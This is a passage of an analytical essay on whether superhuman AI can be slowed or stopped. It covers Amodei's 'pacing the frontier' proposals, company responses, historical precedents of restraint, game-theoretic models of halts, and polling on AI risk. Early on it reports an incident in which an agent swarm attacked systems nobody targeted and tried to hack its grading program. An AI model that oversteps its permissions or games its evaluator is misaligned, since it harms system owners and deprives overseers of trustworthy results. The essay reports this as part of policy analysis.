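In the same essay, Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He did not apply the point to his own claim that nobody can slow AI, which may also be self-fulfilling. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written between that essay and his September one, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. The two remedies for such a mismatch in speed are faster politics and slower AI.

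On 12 September 2026, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was convinced partly by the pace of AI progress, which he said had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also convinced by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The agents did harm whether or not they wanted anything, so Andreessen's point that machines have no wishes does little to address this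 fear.

Amodei called his remedy "pacing the frontier" and divided it into three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
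- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Training and technical progress would continue under this plan. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time. He compared studying the dangers of the weak models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

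That explains why extra time has become useful, but in January Amodei objected that rivals would never allow it. The new plan only partly answers that objection. Evaluators would let companies check one another's promises, and governments could bind the companies under their jurisdiction. Authoritarian countries remain the main difficulty, and Amodei wanted to approach them only "to the extent this is possible". The January essay already envisaged part of the plan, common legal rules for companies in democracies. His estimate of the danger changed most, and with it how much slowing he thought worth attempting.

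Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is the same objection made earlier to a single p(doom). He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing.

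He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. These are reasons not to want a halt, but they do not show that one is impossible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic backed the November essay with several measures. It had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei insisted that no incident caused the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.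 It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, though not the sale of existing ones (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The most novel measure is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times points out. If a company produced a new frontier model every 90 days and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days, about 16% longer, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

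These steps show that a leading company can hold back somewhat without waiting for its rivals. They are too short to test the January claim about substantial slowing, and Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

### What the other company heads agreed to

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models and sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it a day later. *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes him as saying the "direction" was correct but the details needed refining.

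Altman was the most specific of the three. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which directly rejects the race argument Vinge made in 1993. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

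Zuckerberg did accept some oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. The signatories included Meta, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, and Zuckerberg spoke there of the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord falls short of a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

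| Company head | Position on pacing | Specific commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators | Agreement with METR, training delay, 14-day wait, pause in general releases |
| Altman, OpenAI | In favour | Embedded evaluators | GPT-6 Astra on the market by mid-September; White House accord |
| Musk, SpaceX and xAI | In favour | None in his endorsement | White House accord |
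| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | In favour, with changes | None in his endorsement | White House accord, signed by Google |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | None on pacing | White House accord |

In August OpenAI said that it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. But by 17 September it had released the model, and its president, Greg Brockman, was announcing the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, saw a worrying decline in how far outsiders could follow the model's reasoning. They thought that competition might weaken companies' motive to keep reasoning visible, and that regulation could help. Shah and Dragan work for a competitor, but Altman and Amodei had both said that this kind of competitive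 pressure should not decide the matter.

DeepMind's leaders have publicly supported pacing while giving shorter forecasts. Shane Legg, its co-founder, called Amodei's proposal worth considering and still put the chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028 at 50%. In October Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, down from the three to five he had given earlier in the year. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report on the interview by the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻, adds that he considers bad regulation worse than none. Wanting a slower pace is consistent with predicting a fast one, but Hassabis's forecast does not include an estimate of how much later AGI would come if the industry did what he had endorsed in September.

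Some critics accept that the pace of AI development is a choice but object to who would make it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," and argues that technology follows money and that regulation changes where the money is. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he does not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company he thinks is winning the race. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a harsher charge, that Amodei's plan would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. The later discussion of trust covers suspicions that such warnings are marketing, but even if correct, those suspicions would not show that slowing down is impossible or unwise.

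### Do these writers treat the future as fixed?

As mentioned earlier, *The Stories We Govern By* found that all three imaginaries of AI present its path as predetermined. Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, who wrote the paper, based this finding on one manifesto-like text from each group. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* for believers in existential risk because they consider MIRI the largest and most established organisation in that camp. They chose Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists because that group has few formal organisations. For the critics, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms of AI such as those to marginalised communities.

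Oldenburg and Papyshev asked four sets of questions about each text: what the future will look like, who wins and loses in it and which values matter, whether AI continues past progress or breaks with it, and whether AI's development is presented as inevitable or as something people can shape. They read the texts closely but did not count passages. Three texts cannot represent three movements, and they call their result a snapshot.

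Oldenburg and Papyshev see a different kind of determinism in each text. They call MIRI's "explicitly fatalistic". Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but believes that only free markets lead to prosperity. DAIR's researchers expect AI to entrench inequality as long as elites control it. But Oldenburg and Papyshev also find an exception in each text. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments build an "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen expects prosperity unless regulators obstruct it, and DAIR's researchers expect inequality to deepen unless communities resist.

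The quoted passages support a conditional reading, in which the outcome depends on what people do, better than a fatalistic one. MIRI writes that misaligned superintelligence "will be able to destroy us", which is the lethality premise, and then asks for an international halt. DAIR's researchers "dare to imagine better futures" and defend the right to refuse to build a harmful system, so they are a poor example of critics who think reform is futile. Andreessen comes closest to determinism, but his anger at regulators suggests he thinks they can affect the outcome.

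Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they observe that all three texts describe a critical juncture, at which everything depends on taking one radical course immediately. This framing can narrow debate by making modest measures look pointless. Amodei's September essay also describes a critical juncture, but he proposes three steps of increasing difficulty, and the first needs only one willing company.

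Rehak examined a dozen common narratives about AI, including those about its autonomy, neutrality and power to predict, and asked what each assumes and whether research supports it. Rehak argues that saying an AI system acts or decides diverts attention from the organisations that design, buy and run it, a criticism that applies to writers in every camp. Part of the technical case is now out of date. Rehak describes chatbots as recombining the texts they learned from, which does not fit well with models that make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Rehak also describes AI systems as tools whose purposes people set from outside, but some agents attack targets nobody gave them. The argument about responsibility still holds, because a company can be answerable for what its agents do whether or not they have intentions.

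Rehak also distinguishes forecasts of the weather, which obeys physical laws, from forecasts of social behaviour, which hold only if people go on acting as they did before. Some police software that predicted where crimes would happen was right in less than 1% of cases. Amodei's argument in January that rivals would keep going was a social forecast. Within eight months, the heads of three rival companies had said publicly that they favoured a slower pace. These statements do not refute him yet, since a company can endorse a slowdown and keep working at the same pace.

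## Is a superior AI in fact unavoidable?

Nobody has shown that AI more capable than humans is unavoidable, but preventing it forever would probably be very hard, mainly because of competition. How much choice this leaves depends on how many actors could build such an AI, how easily they can monitor one another, and what each expects the others to do.

### The argument from competition

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, makes the most careful version of this argument. Scholars reject determinism partly because detailed records show people, not technology, making the decisions. In 2015 Dafoe proposed a mechanism by which those decisions could produce a regular long-run pattern. Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or militarily stronger, its neighbours must follow or lose resources to it. In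 the long run, the societies that survive are the ones that adopted powerful technologies, whether or not many people wanted that. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered the old objection that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and by his account Japan lost the skill. Historians dispute how completely it gave up firearms, but the policy lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated the damage his cannon could do on shore. Fifteen years later reformers had overthrown the regime and Japan was rushing to industrialise. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts the same policy as a case of successful restraint in *Paths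 Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Both descriptions are fair, because restraint worked only as long as the sea kept competitors away.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, also argue that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology because leaders fear attack or coercion. This supports Dafoe's account of how technologies spread, but it is weaker support for the claim that someone will inevitably invent them, since most states rely on technology invented abroad.

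The mechanism also requires that the technology benefit whoever adopts it. If the lethality premise is true, superintelligence gives its builder no lasting advantage. Competition could still lead people to build it by mistake, and they would have no chance to learn from the result. But people can also learn without a disaster. Dafoe points out that engineers test wings in wind tunnels instead of repeatedly crashing aircraft. Governments could likewise reject superintelligence because of what they expect it to do, if they believe the warnings.

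### Would somebody else invent it?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the bolder claim that humanity is like a stream flowing into a valley, and that barriers can only delay it. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after earlier ones make them possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

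Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone ready. But no government tried to stop them both, so their case doesn't show that one would have failed. The examples also include only things that people did invent, so we cannot learn from them how many possible inventions nobody pursued. Some of the inventions were also cheap to develop. Hall worked in a woodshed, while a company that trains a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, so far fewer people could repeat the work.

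Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact with each other have invented similar things. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency and a professional army. *No True Scotland*, from the newsletter criticalmaas, replies with premodern societies whose technologies diverged, and concludes that people have more viable paths than they assume. In one case of divergence, Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but not on carts. A determinist can answer that a cart is of little use without animals to pull it. But if local conditions can keep a technology from developing, laws and treaties may do so too, since they are also conditions under which inventors work.

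Countries around the world have held back human cloning, and the United States has held back nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think the proper test is a technology that has no substitute and brings quick, overwhelming gains, such as nuclear weapons. The distinction is useful, and AI is probably among the technologies that are hard to restrict. But countries have shown more restraint with nuclear weapons than Barnett and colleagues suggest. According to Maas in Verfassungsblog, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and anyone who accepts the lethality premise would think even one superintelligence was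 too many.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a halt to full automation would eventually fail, but they accept that barriers cause delay, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can bring full automation forward, other people can put it off, so even if Barnett and colleagues are right, people have some control over when it happens. A philosopher writing on the South African site Stuff advises readers to notice who claims that AI is inevitable, since AI companies make money from its adoption, though that does not make the claim false.

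Open-weight models make that control harder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and no government can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But open-weight models mostly spread abilities that already exist. If the leading companies stopped, open-weight developers could catch up, but they would then have to pay for further progress themselves.

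### Who would have to stop

The best practical reason to think a halt is possible is that few companies and suppliers are involved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few firms, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The data centres that use the chips need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A coalition of governments could therefore track chips, inspect data centres and limit the computing power used in each training run.

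Algorithms are much harder to control, because a better training method can be an idea in somebody's head. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Suppose that the leading developer pauses and a rogue project has a tenth of its computing power. The rogue project catches up once better methods have made its computing ten times as effective, which takes

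log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months.

A project with a hundredth of the computing power would need about 53 months to catch up. The estimate is uncertain because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, a range that would let a project with a tenth of the computing power catch up in 17 to 47 months. A pause would probably also slow the search for better methods, while AI that does research could speed it up.

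Ruling out all secret research would take an amount of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He also sees a problem with letting safe projects continue. A country seeking permission to build its next model would have to show an international body how the model worked, and some of the inspectors might pass the secrets to its rivals. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous kinds of AI for at least a few years, but that secret progress in algorithms might defeat a halt meant to last decades.

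### What past restraint shows

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many need further study. In Verfassungsblog he mentions radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. In one case involving AI, DARPA, the American military's research agency, decided in the early 1990s to end a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

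Some of these cases are weak evidence of restraint, because the abandoned projects were expensive and did not work. Maas replies that historians also make the opposite mistake. When a state gives up a weapon because of its risks, historians may assume that the weapon could never have worked.

The 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar in California is a popular precedent for restraining a technology. The year before, leading researchers had asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their colleagues complied, and the Asilomar meeting replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The work then resumed, so Asilomar is a precedent for slowing research more than for banning it permanently.

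Restraint has lasted longer in human germline editing, which makes changes to embryos that later generations inherit. Many countries forbid it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The rules failed to stop him, but other scientists have not followed his example.

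Politics and poor economics limited supersonic airliners. The US Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde served a few routes until 2003. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in 2025, which shows that a later government can undo even long-standing restraint.

The worst precedent for an AI treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992. The United States, which had renounced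 biological weapons in 1969, suffered no decisive disadvantage, but a country that kept an AI treaty while its rival secretly built superintelligence might.

| Technology | Profit from going ahead | Military value | Ease of detecting a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early DNA experiments | Large, but years away | Uncertain | Hard | Short pause, then safety rules |
| Human germline editing | Small so far | Little | Hard before a birth | Broad restraint, one notorious breach |
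| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Little | Very easy | Few built, and a long ban over American land |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Considerable but unreliable | Hard | Long, secret Soviet breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost none | Very high | Fairly easy | Most programmes abandoned, nine nuclear states |
| Advanced AI | Very large, even for early versions | Probably very high | Fairly easy for large data centres, hard for algorithms | Undecided |

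Unlike AI, none of these earlier technologies combined large, immediate profits with great military value. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe says that nuclear energy was useful but not crucial, while AI could transform every sector of the economy. In 2022, Maas listed conditions that had helped past restraint but seemed weak or absent for AI. They included a long development period without profitable products, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Chatbots and coding tools already earn money, so AI companies do not have to wait decades for a return.

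AI is easier to control than biological weapons in one respect, because a large training run needs a great many chips. A government might also have a selfish reason not to build a superintelligence. The Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention and expect to survive, but a government that believed superintelligence would be lethal would expect its own system to kill its own people.

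### How long a halt could last

Suppose that five governments or companies are able to break a halt, that each has a 5% chance of doing so in any year, and that they decide independently. Ten years then give them 5 × 10 = 50 opportunities. The halt lasts only if they pass up every one, which has a probability of

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

If each has only a 0.5% yearly chance of breaking the halt, the probability that it lasts ten years is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.78.

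| Actors able to break the halt | Yearly chance for each | Length of halt | Chance that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2 years | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5% | 10 years | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10 years | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10 years | 0.08 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a short halt is much easier to keep than a long one. They also show that adding actors can cancel the benefit of making each one more reliable. Better algorithms would tend to add actors by reducing the computing power needed to train a model. If that requirement kept halving every 8 months for ten years, it would fall by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, and a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take three. The trend may not last that long, but a halt that ignored it would soon be useless. Carlsmith suggests planning from the start to tighten the limits on computing over time.

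The model underestimates the chance that the halt will hold, for two reasons. It assumes that the actors decide independently, but the same crisis might tempt all of them at once. In the extreme case where all five would break the halt in the same years, the probability that it lasts ten years rises from 0.08 to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The model also treats the first breach as the end, although inspectors might discover a rogue project and shut it down before it caught up.

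If the yearly chance of a breach never changes, a breach will end the halt sooner or later, even if that chance is tiny. This is one of the best arguments that superior AI will come eventually. But the chance could fall as inspections improve and people get used to the rule. If it started at 5% for each of the five actors and halved every year, the halt would have about a 60% chance of lasting forever.

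### What each side expects of the other

How tempted an actor is to break a halt depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Imagine that you are one of two powers, each choosing between restraint and racing. Each number is the value of an outcome to you, and your rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

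Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. If q is the probability that your rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4q to you on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means q has to be above 2/3.

Suppose you think your rival is 75% likely to hold back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3 and racing 2.75, so you hold back. Then a series of speeches about an unstoppable race lowers your estimate to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so you race. Your rival sees this and races too, and each of you gets 2 when you could both have had 4. The technology and the payoffs are the same as before, so the race was caused by the belief that it was coming.

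Trust is harder to maintain among more powers. If five powers face this choice and restraint works for one power only when the other four also hold back, each of those four has to be more than 90% likely to do so.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each power does better by racing, whatever it believes about its rival. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. If a power thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, racing is worth 2 + 3q on average and restraint is worth 4q, which is always less. Both powers therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Penalties or inspections that make racing less attractive can help, but reassuring speeches cannot.

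Carlsmith thinks the common assumption that AI is a prisoner's dilemma may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each country values the outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a future led by your own country is worth 1, a future led by the rival is worth v, and a shared future is worth the average of 1 and v. If your rival goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 to you, and going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Going slowly is better whenever v is greater than 1/9, so racing against a cautious rival makes sense only for a government that considers a future led by its rival little better than extinction.

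That conclusion depends on governments believing the risk figures. A government that sees no danger in superintelligence may race whatever others do and may not even want a joint slowdown, which makes it harder to deal with than a player in either game. Another government may think a race so dangerous that restraint is best whatever others do. In the table of payoffs, this happens if mutual racing is worth −1 instead of 2, because racing is then worth 4q − 1, always less than the 4q from restraint.

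Public statements cannot settle whether AI competition is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Several company heads later called for a slower pace themselves. People in either game would say such things, because in both games they prefer mutual restraint to a race. A better test would be whether a company or country holds back once it is confident that its rivals will.

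The stag hunt seems the better model for governments that take the risk of extinction seriously, because winning is worth little if the winner probably dies. But nobody knows how many governments take the risk seriously, and the United States and China have only begun to talk about it.

### Predictions that help to come true

A self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief, as when a rumor of insolvency ruins a sound bank in Merton's example. In a stag hunt, the belief that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling in this way, but not if the rival was going to race anyway, because then the belief was true from the start.

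The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how expectations acquire this power in research and industry. Researchers promise that a technology will soon do something remarkable. If companies and funding bodies find the promise credible, they put it on their agendas and set targets. The targets turn into requirements, because a company that ignores them risks falling behind and a researcher who misses them may lose funding. New results support new promises, and the cycle starts again. This can happen without anyone giving orders, as long as everyone expects everyone else to take the promise seriously.

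Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that was partly self-fulfilling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. He later changed the interval to two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published joint roadmaps of what its suppliers had to achieve, and by when, to keep up the pace. A company that planned for slower progress would have brought its chips to market too late. But expectations could sustain the pace only because engineers were able to make transistors smaller, and progress has slowed as the parts approach the size of atoms.

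Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws are this generation's Moore's law. People also use the two in similar ways. Companies buy more chips because scaling laws predict that doing so will produce better models, and because they expect their competitors to buy more too.

Predictions can also provoke resistance that stops them from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that results from people expecting superhuman AI, perhaps before any such AI exists. If workers believe a confident forecast of mass unemployment, for instance, they may strike or vote for laws that slow AI down, though the same forecast might prompt investors to move faster.

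Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 about rhetoric that presents AI as a race one country or company must win. They argued that this rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it discourages open discussion of what AI is for and may start a race. An actual race gives developers reason to neglect safety and increases the risk of conflict, and the winner may gain dangerous power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended that leaders describe AI as a shared project.

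The Cold War missile race is a partial parallel. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had very few. The United States still deployed about a thousand, and the Soviet Union later built up a large force. The two powers were hostile enough that they would probably have built many missiles without the false alarm, so the alarm may have affected the speed and scale of the race more than whether it happened. If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, race rhetoric cannot be the original cause of the race, but it can still make matters worse by persuading governments that inspections and agreements are not worth trying.

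### Eventually, soon, or in its present form

Someone who calls superior AI inevitable may mean that it will arrive one day, arrive soon, or arrive in the form companies are now building.

The most plausible claim is that a superior AI will arrive eventually. Computing has become cheaper, AI methods have improved, and the incentives to build a superior AI are likely to remain. But its arrival would be certain only if no restrictions on building one could ever keep the risk of a breach low enough. Even someone who is sure that superintelligence will come eventually can care a great deal whether it comes in 2030 or 2080, since the later date would give safety researchers more time.

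The early arrival of a superior AI depends on enormous spending by a few companies, and investors or governments could reduce that spending. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Andy Matuschak's notes on an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, describes people who hope to create something like a god but give up on a slowdown because coordination "seems hard". To show what people can do when they take a threat seriously, Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's point that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. A fraction of that effort could probably delay superintelligence, although no government is attempting it.

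The claim that AI must take its present form is the hardest to defend. AI companies are trying to build systems that are general, highly capable and able to act on their own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building "tool AI" instead, which would not combine all three properties. Carlsmith thinks people would lose more of AI's benefits this way than Aguirre hopes.

Barnett and colleagues argue that autonomous machines will outcompete tools that need a human operator. Even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. This is a strong argument about cost, but buyers and lawmakers also care about safety and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Luke Drago replies directly in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

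The history of AI supports both sides. Maas suggests in Verfassungsblog that early investment in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades. If so, funding decisions helped determine what kind of AI we have. Dafoe thinks neural networks had to wait until computing was cheap enough, and that somebody would then have discovered their value anyway. Both explanations can be right if funding affected the length of the delay and the price of computing set a minimum.

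People can also change how they use a technology after it has spread. Stuff points out that smartphones had come to seem an inevitable part of life before American school districts began to ban them. Such a change would come too late, however, for a superintelligence that had already escaped human control.

Choosing a safer form of AI in advance is also difficult. Dafoe says it requires identifying two workable paths and predicting where each will lead, and that people are bad at both. He adds that big investments make it harder to change direction later, so companies and governments should ask what a project will commit them to before funding it.

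## How many people think AI is dangerous, and how many think it cannot be stopped?

Most Americans are worried about AI and want companies to develop it more slowly. A majority are also concerned that it could threaten human survival, but only about a quarter consider extinction likely. Pollsters know much less about how many people think AI is unstoppable, because they have rarely asked. In the survey that came closest to asking, two thirds of respondents expected somebody to build superhuman AI, and nearly as many objected to building it under present conditions.

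### How worried Americans are

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. By June 2025 the figure was 50%, with 10% more excited, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but that small difference is unlikely to explain why the ratio of concern to excitement rose from about two to one to more than five to one.

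Worry about AI is common even among frequent users, so unfamiliarity does not explain it either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, yet 55% of them were more concerned than excited about it in June, the first majority in that age group. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an August survey in which 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

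Roser compared five surveys from 2026, and in every one more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The size of the gap depends on which answers a survey offers. Pew's question has a middle answer, which 37% chose in June. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought the drawbacks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Pew's 9% figure therefore greatly understates how many people see some good in AI.

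One pollster found much more favourable views than these. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful. The essay doesn't give the sample size or the full wording for this question, so it is hard to tell why the result differs.

Expectations of AI also vary by area of life. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas, some surveyed in February and March and the rest in June and July. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. For jobs, 12% expected a positive effect and 58% a negative one, and for privacy the figures were 6% and 69%. Many people evidently share the optimists' hope for new cures, but most do not expect similar benefits in the rest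 of their lives.

### "Could", "likely" and "will"

The most widely quoted figure on extinction comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Roser infers that most Americans believe there is a risk of extinction. That is a fair reading, but the answers do not show how large they think the risk is. "Could" covers any chance above zero, and concern depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how probable. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire and still put the chance of one at well under 1% a year.

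Fewer people agree when a question asks about likelihood. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In the same week, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens about a stronger claim, adapted from Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). People can accept this lethality premise without believing that anybody will build one.

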